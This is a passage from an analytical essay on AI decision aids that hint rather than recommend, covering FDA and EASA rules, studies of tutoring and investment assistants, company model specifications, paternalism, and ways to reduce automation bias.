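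One criterion for software not to count as a medical device is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets this criterion, because the user probably won't have enough time for the review. Such software therefore remains a medical device, which the FDA oversees but does not ban on these grounds.

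Under the 2022 guidance, time-critical use was also a reason for software to fail a separate criterion, on whether it supports a professional's judgement. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency has removed time-critical use from that criterion but still considers it when judging whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. The change therefore has limited practical effect on urgent software.

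The FDA's examples show how urgency can change the treatment of otherwise similar software:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would oversee it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
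| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide an immediate response |

The examples in the left column give a single recommendation or prediction, which fails the criterion on supporting judgement. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A list of options satisfies the criterion on supporting judgement, even if the software ranks them.

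The FDA's line between regulated and unregulated software therefore differs from the line between hints and recommendations. A ranked list of treatments can avoid device regulation if the doctor has time to review it. An alarm that warns of possible sepsis is a device, even though it leaves the choice of treatment open, because it gives a specific diagnosis and is used in an urgent decision. A designer could not avoid oversight just by replacing the recommended treatment with a warning.

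The FDA bases its position partly on automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information. Automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt, so the concern also covers missing hints. The guidance cites only one source for the claim about urgency, a 2004 conference paper by Cummings on time-critical decision support. The experiment by Rastogi and colleagues adds only weak support. A stronger, practical argument is that a doctor with no time to examine the basis for an alert cannot review it independently, whether or not time pressure increases bias.

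#### Aviation in the European Union

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI mainly by the role people keep. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, without a link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
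| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with a person and makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Hints and recommendations about a diversion would both be EASA level 1 if the pilot makes the decision. EASA's detailed guidance divides this level into 1A (help with gathering and analysing information) and 1B (help with choosing an action). The hint table would probably be 1A and the recommendations 1B. A system that chose an airport and began the diversion while the pilot supervised would be level 2.

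An emergency can reduce the difference between levels 1 and 2. A pilot who has ten seconds to accept a recommended airport officially decides, but may do little more than a supervisor who could stop an automatic diversion. Designers should therefore test whether pilots have enough time to reject a recommendation, as well as whether the screen lets them.

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA covered levels 1 and 2 and introduced *human-AI teaming* as the central idea of level 2. A proposed third issue of the guidance adds level 3, where EASA says the person may be at a remote location or absent during the operation.

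EASA is also preparing more formal requirements, and has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that this proposal covers levels 1 and 2, including human factors, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

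## Chat assistants that hint instead of answering

The marks in the cockpit table follow rules that the designers wrote before the flight. A chat assistant built on a large language model generates each hint when the user asks for it. It can tailor the hint to the user's reasoning, but nobody has checked the wording in advance.

In an invented exchange, the captain of Flight 3378 types, "We'll continue to Vienna because the forecast shows 2.6 tonnes on landing," and an assistant replies, "Does that forecast include the drag of the landing gear?" A table of marks can include this point only if its designer foresaw the problem. A language model might produce the question in response to the pilot's stated reason. It might also produce an irrelevant question or a false claim about the gear.

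Unchecked wording is a risk because small differences in phrasing can change what people think. The experiments with autocomplete and with chatbot questions that produced false memories showed this. An airline can test a red mark on 100 pilots and know that the next pilot will see the same mark. If a language model writes the hints, the test covers only some of the hints pilots might read.

### Comments inside the user's own plan

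*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant that gave hints with one that gave recommendations on an investment task. The 21 participants had to build a portfolio for an imaginary, fairly cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years. They could choose from 31 exchange-traded funds, each of which held shares in many companies. The portfolio was meant to be diversified, or spread widely enough that a fall in one region or industry would not ruin it.

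Participants invested 10,000 dollars without AI in the first round, set in 2024. They got another 10,000 dollars in each of two later rounds, set in 2026 and 2028, for which the researchers invented prices and economic news. Each participant used one assistant in the second round and the other in the third, in random order. Both assistants ran on the language model GPT-4o and could reply only once per round.

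- **RecommendAI** had a button that produced a list of funds to add or remove.
- **ExtendAI** asked the participant to write down which funds they planned to buy or sell, and why. It returned the same text with comments in bold at the relevant points, for example on two funds that overlapped.

ExtendAI's comments are hints under the definition used here, as long as they don't name a fund to choose. The researchers instructed the model not to recommend specific funds, but it occasionally did so in a trial run, and the final version still sometimes mentioned a fund as a possible alternative. A model may not always follow an instruction to avoid recommendations.

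| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the round | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined, of 31 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Mental effort, out of 100 | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Participants who found it helpful | 17 | 15 |
| Participants who gained new insights | 11 | 14 |
| Participants confident in their decision | 14 | 18 |
| Participants satisfied after seeing the result | 14 | 9 |
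| Participants who preferred it | 10 | 11 |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions, but the evidence is very thin. Participants added an average of 0.7 more countries with ExtendAI, but individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2 countries. ExtendAI also did more to balance the portfolio across countries, while RecommendAI did slightly more to balance it across industries. The researchers ran no significance tests because they regarded the study as exploratory.

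The clearest difference is in confidence. With RecommendAI, 18 people were confident in their decision, but only nine were satisfied after seeing how the portfolio had performed. With ExtendAI, both numbers were 14. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on RecommendAI, or that they felt less responsible for its suggestions and blamed it when prices fell. Satisfaction is a poor measure of a decision, though, because a well-diversified portfolio can lose money, and the researchers had made up the prices in this study.

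Participants examined more funds with ExtendAI, which fits the idea that hints keep people working from the facts. But unlike RecommendAI, ExtendAI both made people write out a plan and commented on it. Writing took 8.4 minutes on average, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. A third group that wrote a plan but received no comments would have shown how much the AI contributed.

It is also hard to say which assistant had more influence. With ExtendAI, 23% of the final trades were not in the participant's written plan, while RecommendAI had suggested 45% of the trades made with it. But the 45% includes trades that people would have made anyway, and some participants said they had already thought of most of its recommendations.

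#### What users disliked

People who disliked RecommendAI mostly said it came too early. One complained that it did not know what he wanted to do at that stage. Another admitted following it without much thought and giving it more freedom than he normally would. Some could not tell what its suggestions were based on. One said he skimmed its output but read ExtendAI's comments more carefully because they were about his own text.

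ExtendAI had the opposite problem, because it depended on what the user had already thought. Several participants wanted fresher ideas and found the comments too general to act on. People whose plans were still vague said they benefited most. Those with a detailed plan gained little, partly because there was less to improve and partly because they did not want to change it. One said that people at that point treat the feedback as noise, even though it might not be.

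Some participants also used the comments to reassure themselves. One noticed that he had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy, and another warned that such confirmation could make him overconfident. Any system that comments on the user's own plan carries this risk. The user has already reached an answer, and if a comment praises the plan before mentioning its weakness, the user can stop reading at the praise.

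The assistant that hinted and the one that recommended both failed to persuade participants who wanted to react to the economic news. The researchers had designed both to consider only diversification and long-term prospects, as the imaginary investor wished. These participants were trying to predict the next two years instead, so they ignored advice that was probably sensible for a ten-year investment.

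Individual reactions varied widely. One participant reflected more with RecommendAI because he had to decide whether its suggestions made sense. Another found RecommendAI more work than ExtendAI because he wanted to check every point. Most participants came from the researchers' own networks and mailing lists, so the almost even split in preferences may not hold for investors in general.

### Hints for someone who wants to learn

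Unlike the investors, who wanted a good portfolio, a student doing practice problems wants both to get the right answers and to be able to solve similar problems later without help. An assistant that supplies correct answers can help with the first aim but harm the second.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a chat assistant that hints instead of answering in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in grades nine to eleven, from about fifty classrooms, took part in autumn 2023. They had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum.

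The researchers assigned students at random to three kinds of help:

- The control group practised with textbooks and class notes.
- The second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with only a simple instruction to act as a mathematics tutor.
- The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model, GPT-4. As Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains, it included input from teachers and gave hints in place of direct answers.

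The students then took an exam without AI. The table sets the control group's average at 100 to make the relative differences easier to see.

| Group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | Close to 100 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. If the control group had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127%, and its safeguards largely prevented the drop in exam marks.

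This trial is the strongest evidence for hints in education, because it was large and randomised and measured what students could do afterwards. It shows that hints avoided most of the harm, but not that they taught students more than a textbook would have. Marks more than doubled during practice without a matching gain in the exam. A teacher who judged either chatbot by practice marks would have badly overestimated how much students were learning.

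The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of hints. GPT Tutor had the teachers' input as well as the instruction not to give answers. That input may have made its help more accurate or better suited to the lesson, and either could have improved learning. A third chatbot with the same input and permission to answer directly would have separated the effect of the hints from the effect of the input.

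GPT-4 in 2023 was much worse at math than the models students can use now, so part of the harm from GPT Base may have come from wrong explanations, which would be less common today. But a chatbot that is nearly always right gives students even less reason to work through a problem themselves, so students could also become more tempted to rely on better models.

#### A full solution can also teach

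*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari, suggests that giving students the answer may not be enough to explain poor learning. The study compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, and no help, with 274 participants across four areas of mathematics. The average learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% without help. Only the ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without help.

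The help included worked solutions, which, unlike bare answers, let people follow each step and reuse the method. The students with GPT Base could get an answer and move on. Learning may therefore depend on whether the student does some of the reasoning, and a hint is one way to ensure that.

ChatGPT's help produced larger gains than the tutors' help in all four areas. The differences were not statistically significant, but that may be only because the study was too small, so it does not establish that the two kinds of help are equally good, despite its title.

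### Hints that lead to a known answer

A mathematics tutor knows the answer to which its hints should lead. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, make this explicit. They give a language model the question and the correct answer, and ask it for a series of hints that reveal a little more each time. The formal requirement for each hint is:

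P(correct answer given the question and the hint) < 1

The hint must leave some chance that the learner will still get the answer wrong. This requirement is so weak that a hint giving the first letter of the answer meets it, even though such a hint teaches the learner nothing about the subject.

In a decision aid, such a series of hints would be a disguised recommendation. If an assistant had already chosen Hanover and kept asking leading questions until the pilot named it, the pilot would be following the assistant's choice without knowing it. The same technique is honest in a quiz, where everyone knows that the tutor has the correct answer.

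Jangra and Muresan compared two ways of producing the hints. *Static* hints depend only on the question, the answer and the earlier hints. *Dynamic* hints also depend on the learner's wrong attempts. In one case, the participant had to name the kingdom of living things to which two organisms belong. The participant answered "worms", so the assistant pointed out that worms are not a kingdom. The participant then tried "bacteria", and the assistant mentioned athlete's foot and thrush, two familiar infections that the organisms cause. The participant then gave the correct answer, "fungus".

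The researchers recruited 46 people and analysed the results of the 41 who had asked for at least five hints. Almost all of them had a university degree. Each person answered ten science questions without hints, ten with static hints and ten with dynamic hints, and could ask for up to four hints per question.

| | No hints | Static hints | Dynamic hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 10 | 6.36 | 7.61 | 7.88 |
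| Wrong attempt followed by a hint and then the right answer | Not applicable | 24% | 31% |
| Hints that participants said gave away the answer | Not applicable | 15% | 18% |

Both kinds of hint helped people answer more questions. Dynamic hints made participants more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a mistake, which suggests that responding to the learner's reasoning helps. But participants also reported more giveaways with dynamic hints, a very small but statistically significant difference. Hints that target a learner's exact mistake can easily correct too much.

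Jangra and Muresan conclude that learners favoured hints that made the answer easier to retrieve over hints that encouraged reflection, but their figures only partly support this. In 109 cases, a hint took someone directly from a wrong answer to the right one. Participants rated 83% of these hints highly but said only 59% had taught them something new, so they evidently liked some hints simply because they led to the right answer.

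However, across all 1,149 hints, satisfaction correlated at 0.50 with learning something new and at only 0.22 with giving away the answer. Squaring these figures shows that learning something new accounts for about 25% of the variation in satisfaction, and giving away the answer for about 5%. Several participants also complained about hints that were too close to the answer. Jangra and Muresan describe some participants as wanting to do well in the quiz and others as wanting to understand the concepts.

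The experiment had no later test without hints, so it cannot show which kind taught people more. Given the results of the Turkish trial, a better score while help is available is not good evidence of learning.

#### Checking hints before anyone reads them

The researchers also tried to automatically detect hints that gave away the answer. A program that searched each hint for the words of the answer found only 7.5% of the hints that participants said had revealed it. It missed "volcanic" when the answer was "volcano", and "the first element on the periodic table" when the answer was hydrogen. A language model found 18%, but participants did not think the answer had been given away in about three-quarters of the hints it flagged.

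These checks were fairly simple because the program had the one correct answer to search for. A filter for a decision aid would have no such answer, and would have to detect when a comment favours one airport or fund without naming it. Newer models are probably better judges than the one in this experiment, but a designer would still need to compare their judgments with how real users react.

### Study modes

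In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added learning modes to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In these modes, the assistant mainly guides the student with questions and short steps. A student who wants the answer can switch back to the ordinary assistant.

GPT Tutor resembles these modes, but the trial results may not carry over to them. Teachers contributed input to GPT Tutor for the specific lessons, while a general study mode has to handle any problem a student brings. Students with GPT Tutor also could not switch to GPT Base when they got stuck. A study mode might work well for students who stay in it but do little for a class where most students leave it whenever homework is due.

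Giving a model different instructions does not necessarily produce different results. Jangra and Muresan describe an experiment in which Lieb and Goel compared several teaching instructions for NewtBot, a physics tutor for German secondary schools, with a general-purpose chatbot. The experiment found no significant difference, probably because the groups were small. A fair test of a study mode would randomly assign students to that mode or the ordinary assistant, let them switch as they normally could, and give them an exam some weeks later without access to either.

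### What the companies want their models to do

Outside a study mode, the assistant's general instructions and training determine whether it answers, hints or does both. OpenAI describes the behaviour it intends in a public document called the Model Spec. Anthropic has a document with a similar purpose, called Claude's constitution. A model may fall short of the aims in either document.

#### OpenAI's Model Spec

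The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. A developer is a company or school that builds a product on the model. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* explains that users and developers can change guidelines because these defaults suit many cases but not every user.

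An adult who asks ChatGPT for hints or a plain answer can normally get either. But if a school builds a tutor and instructs the model never to give the solution, under this order the school's instruction outranks a pupil's request for it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says that the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. They should instead follow instructions in their order of priority, even where some people would disagree with the result. This seems to imply that a model should not withhold a requested answer just because it concludes the user would be better off working it out.

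OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition, has a principle called "Seek the truth together". Under this principle, the assistant should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda of its own. That would rule out the leading questions that steered the pilot towards Hanover, unless the pilot had asked for a quiz.

The principle is about agendas, so it would not rule out an accidental slant. An assistant with no agenda still has to choose which weakness of a plan to mention first, and whether to call it "a small risk" or "a serious concern". The experiments with marks showed that a hint can tilt a judgement when nobody intended it to.

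OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, and one change clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for hints because users' questions contain assumptions. A pilot who asks, "Which shortcut will get us to Vienna?" assumes that Vienna is within reach. If the assistant answers only the literal question, it helps the pilot reason backward. Questioning the assumption first gives the pilot a useful hint that they did not request.

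#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies less on ranking instructions and more on the model's judgement of what the user wants. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and encourage independent thinking over dependence on Claude. Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by manipulation.

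Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether people would approve of relying on it for direct answers if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude should simply help. If the person does want to learn, a finished program would be the wrong kind of help.

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably want the same behaviour in most cases, but they could differ when a student asks for an answer and gives no reason. OpenAI's approach puts more weight on the request itself and on any instruction from the developer, while Anthropic's gives Claude more room to consider what the student is trying to achieve. Considering the student's goal makes it easier to avoid harming a learner, but Claude can guess that goal wrongly.

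### Is it paternalistic to withhold the answer?

When an assistant could answer an adult's question but gives a hint instead, it puts its view of what is good for that person above the person's own, and it takes up their time. These objections are strongest when the user doesn't want to learn the skill, such as someone who needs one formula for a spreadsheet. In the investment study, some participants preferred RecommendAI because its concrete suggestions were easier to act on.

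The usual reply is that hints are paternalistic only if users cannot opt out, and here users choose the mode. A person who turns on hints has decided in advance to do without quick answers, much as someone might ask a friend not to reveal a crossword's solution.

The reply works well for people who know which kind of help suits their purpose, but some evidence suggests that people judge this poorly. In Jangra and Muresan's experiment, participants' views on whether static or dynamic hints had helped them answer more questions were unrelated to how many they had answered with each. Reicherts and colleagues also think ExtendAI's influence was so subtle that users often missed it, though this depends on their uncertain claim that ExtendAI improved the portfolios.

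A student's wishes can also change between Monday, when they sincerely want to learn, and late Thursday night, when they want only the answer. If they can switch modes with one click, they will choose the answer whenever the work gets hard, which is also when a hint would teach the most. Letting them lock the assistant in hint mode for a week would uphold their earlier decision, but the assistant would then sometimes refuse a request from the person it is supposed to obey.

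In a school, the teacher often chooses the mode. This is easier to defend, because pupils are minors and schools already decide when they may use a calculator. But a pupil can open an ordinary chatbot on a phone, so the restriction works only while the pupil accepts it or the teacher is in the room.

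## Ways to make hints less biasing

Designers can change when a hint appears, what it covers, who controls it and how readily the system gives it. Warnings did little to reduce bias in the autocomplete experiments, so changing the system seems more promising than warning users. Most of the evidence comes from systems that give recommendations, because few researchers have tested remedies on hints alone.

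### Deciding before seeing the AI's output

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw photos of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then swap it for something similar with less. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. There were three forcing designs:

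- People answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away, or gave no AI help. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove. The figures for meals where the AI was right are estimated from the other two columns.

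| Help given | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on the meals where the suggestion was wrong, and forcing did not raise overall accuracy. It seems to have reduced both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. By these rough figures, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five.

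The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so how much people like a system is a poor guide to how safe it is.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the first group's accuracy at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%, while the second group's rose only from 3% to 6%. Both groups improved by about 20 percentage points at finding the ingredient alone.

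#### Radiologists rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested having people decide before they see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. A red triangle marked any finding in which the AI had at least 60% confidence. The triangle is a recommendation, because it gives the AI's answer to the question the radiologist has to decide.

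| | AI shown at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| X-rays for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree. As in the meal experiment, bad advice did less harm and good advice helped less, but these differences are small and the groups were tiny.

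Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% limit also gives a rough estimate of the triangle's effect. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the limit than one just below it. For those who decided first, the difference was 11 points. They changed very few answers after seeing the triangles, so their difference must have another cause, perhaps that findings above the limit were easier to see. The triangle probably caused the remaining 13 points. The effect was weaker for life-threatening findings, although Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison only after seeing the results.

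Radiologists who decided first changed just 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. This fits the self-anchoring that Campagner and colleagues measured, and it hurt accuracy here because the AI was more accurate than either group. Deciding first may also have made disagreement less likely to prompt a second opinion. When radiologists reported something the AI had not flagged, those who decided first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI from the start.

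#### Newer tests and doubts about time

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also describes a test in which partial AI solutions, which resemble hints, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than a complete solution. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing made automation bias worse.

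Clinicians doubt they have time for such measures. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Brok and colleagues (2023) asked ophthalmologists about three ways to reduce anchoring in an AI system they already used. The doctors recognised the danger, but they worried that the measures would lengthen procedures and disagreed about whether diagnoses would improve. In an earlier thesis, *Mitigating Bias in AI-supported Decision-making*, Bach, Brok and Nørgaard (2022) reported that some doctors thought the measures unrealistic. Some were also sceptical because they believed experts like themselves outperform automated systems.

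The veterinary study found almost no difference in time, but individual speeds varied so much that an extra minute per X-ray would still fit the data. Participants who decided first also felt that the AI slowed them down more.

Zhang and colleagues object that cognitive forcing leaves people without support during the hardest part of the work. In a cockpit, how much this matters would depend on what the pilot can see while deciding. A designer could answer the objection by showing the plain table first and adding the coloured marks once the pilot has named an airport. This would probably lose much of the time that the marks saved after the engine failure, so it makes more sense when a destination has closed and there is plenty of fuel.

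### Asking questions instead of giving advice

A chat assistant can also make users think by asking them questions. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that studies behaviour, tested this in August 2025 on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. The first had no AI. The second could choose to chat with an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third, which BIT calls "Shown", had to send the same assistant at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their assistant had instructions to ask questions such as "What would a successful outcome look like?" instead of giving solutions.

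The assistant that asked questions gave hints, while the other two versions were free to recommend. Participants answered questions designed to reveal four biases, and one moral question:

- **Decoy effect.** People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one with print and online access. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same high price. A decoy can make the expensive bundle look like a bargain.
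- **Sunk costs.** People had booked a hotel room for a meeting, then learned of a better room that was free. They had already paid either the full $300 or only $30, neither of which they could get back.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver took the route with the lower risk of delay, 11% against 15%. The passenger either caught the flight or missed it, and people then chose a route for the next trip.
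- **Anchoring.** People compared the number of babies born each day in the United States with a random number, either 100 or 50,000, then estimated it. The true figure is about 9,900.
- **Trolley problem.** People judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it.

Each number in the table is the gap in answers between people who saw one version of a question and people who saw the other, calculated from BIT's regressions. For the four biases, a smaller gap means less bias.

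| Question | No AI | AI on request | AI shown | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect (percentage points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Sunk costs (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (births per day) | 23,600 | 9,600 | 800 | 19,600 |
| Trolley problem (percentage points) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56 |

The assistant that people had to consult significantly reduced three biases but significantly increased the decoy effect. The reflective assistant had a significant effect only on the trolley problem, where people judged the two ways of killing one person more alike. BIT suggests that the assistant made people notice the similarities. But consistency is not necessarily better here, since many philosophers think one of the two ways, pushing someone, is worse.

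The anchoring question has a known answer, which made the shown assistant's task easy. The remaining gap is 2,000 births in BIT's chart, while its regression table implies about 800, but the median estimates were close to the truth either way. The reflective assistant could not simply supply the number, and people who had seen the low anchor ended up further from it than people without AI, with a median of about 300 compared with about 590.

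The sunk-cost gap can also shrink without people making better decisions. With the reflective assistant, it fell from 29 to 24 points, though this could be chance. About 53% of people who had paid the full price kept the worse room, compared with 52% without AI. The gap narrowed because more of the people who had paid only $30 kept that room too. With the shown assistant, the share of people who kept it after paying the full price fell to about 32%.

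Advice that warns people about a bias can still reinforce it. In the decoy question, the assistant correctly warned that the print-only subscription pushes people towards the expensive bundle, but then called the bundle the most logical choice.

These results are less certain than the large sample suggests, because many people dropped out. Of those without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those with the shown assistant and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculated that some results could shrink a lot or even reverse if the people who left would have given the most extreme answers. The assistants also had no noticeable effect when people later answered similar decoy and sunk-cost questions without AI.

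The trial therefore gives little evidence that general questions help. A specific hint, such as "The $300 is gone whichever room you choose", might work better, but BIT did not test one separately.

### Showing both sides, and what nobody checked

A table that marks only problems shows the user each airport's drawbacks but not its advantages. On the Hamburg flight, the table marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red but highlighted none of Berlin's advantages. Three pilots still preferred Berlin because it was closer, and one because the crew could get home more easily.

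A balanced hint might add "8 minutes closer than Hanover" (an invented figure) beside the mark on Berlin's braking action. Le and colleagues found that people made better decisions when given evidence for and against each option than when given a recommendation, but nobody has tested this kind of balance on pilots. The designer would also have to compare every airport on the same criteria, because if the system listed three advantages for Berlin and one for Hanover, pilots might count them and treat the result as a ranking. If a runway is dangerous, the system doesn't need to list an advantage beside the warning just for balance.

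Showing advantages as well as problems makes a screen more crowded, and pilots already complained about clutter. The system could show the advantages only when the pilot taps a mark. It could also print the value and the limit together so the pilot can quickly see how serious the problem is. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided.

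A designer could use a tick for "checked and fine" and a grey question mark for "not checked", so that users don't assume every missing mark means there is no problem. At Hanover, a grey mark beside "traffic" would have shown which fact was missing, whereas the researchers' warning was only general.

With 20 airports on the screen, users would soon stop noticing 20 grey marks for traffic. A single line above the table, such as "Not checked: traffic, parking, fire service", would take less space. The system could list traffic first when a destination closes and the fire service first when the landing gear fails. It should also treat old information as unchecked, since a runway report from two hours ago may no longer be true.

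These labels work only for gaps that the designer knows about. A long list of labels could lead users to assume that everything else is complete. A looser limit, like the pathology tool's, would not fill these gaps either, because a system cannot mark facts it has no data on.

### Letting users correct the system

The system could let pilots dismiss the red mark on Berlin's braking action, so that the table matches their own judgement. It could also let them change the limit for braking action, which would remove the mark from every airport where it is needless.

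Zhang and colleagues collected several proposals of this kind from pilots:

- pin airports to the top of the table, hide others or search for ones that are missing
- add an extra column for facts the system doesn't cover
- set their own criteria before seeing recommendations, after which the system could suggest any they had forgotten
- sort airports by broad categories, such as weather or operations

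Pilots could have used the extra column to note the traffic at Hanover, but only if they had already thought of traffic. The system could help the others by suggesting criteria they had forgotten, provided that traffic was on its list. Unlike a recommendation, a suggested criterion leaves the pilot to find out how well each airport meets it.

Control also lets users hide what they don't want to see. A pilot who wants to reach Berlin could dismiss Berlin's marks, much as some pilots edited the criteria to suit their favourite airport. The system should leave a small grey symbol in place of a dismissed mark, so that a second pilot can see that it was there. It should restore the mark if the situation changes, for example after an engine failure.

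Changing settings takes time, and some pilots in the 2023 interviews already found the ranking prototype too complicated. Pilots could make most changes during normal flight, when they have time to spare. In an emergency, dismissing a mark should take one tap.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest a stricter control for important findings on which the AI is confident: a radiologist who disagreed would have to write down the reason or get a second opinion. This could catch careless mistakes, but it would make disagreeing more work than agreeing and could push busy doctors to agree with the AI. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where doctor and AI agree, would avoid that pressure.

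### Choosing how many marks to show

Even a fairly accurate system can add many needless marks to a large table. Suppose it lists 20 airports with 15 criteria each, or 300 values. If all the values are acceptable and the system wrongly marks 5% of them, the pilot sees 15 needless marks.

The designer can reduce this number by setting a stricter limit, so that a value has to look worse before the system marks it. But this also leaves more real problems unmarked. Suppose ten of the 300 values are serious problems and the system marks nine of them at the original limit. The table shows what happens if the limit changes but the system stays equally good at telling problems from harmless values. The figures are invented and assume that the system's readings follow bell curves.

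| Harmless values marked | Needless marks | Serious problems marked | Serious problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

With the 5% limit, about six in ten marks are needless, so pilots may learn to ignore them. With the 1% limit, only about three in ten are needless, but the system misses nearly three times as many serious problems. The chance that an unmarked value has a serious problem also rises from about 0.4% to 0.9%.

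The best limit depends on the criterion. Overlooking a runway that is too short could be disastrous, while overlooking a shortage of parking would mostly be inconvenient, so a designer could accept many needless marks for runway length and very few for parking. Fogliato and colleagues likewise suggest the limit could vary with the type of finding.

#### One mark for each airport

The pilots' idea of marking each airport only as suitable or unsuitable would replace up to 300 marks with 20, but errors on separate criteria would add up. Suppose that one failed criterion makes an airport unsuitable, and that the system wrongly fails 5% of harmless values. If these errors are unrelated, the chance that a perfectly good airport gets the wrong label is:

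1 − 0.95^15 = 0.54

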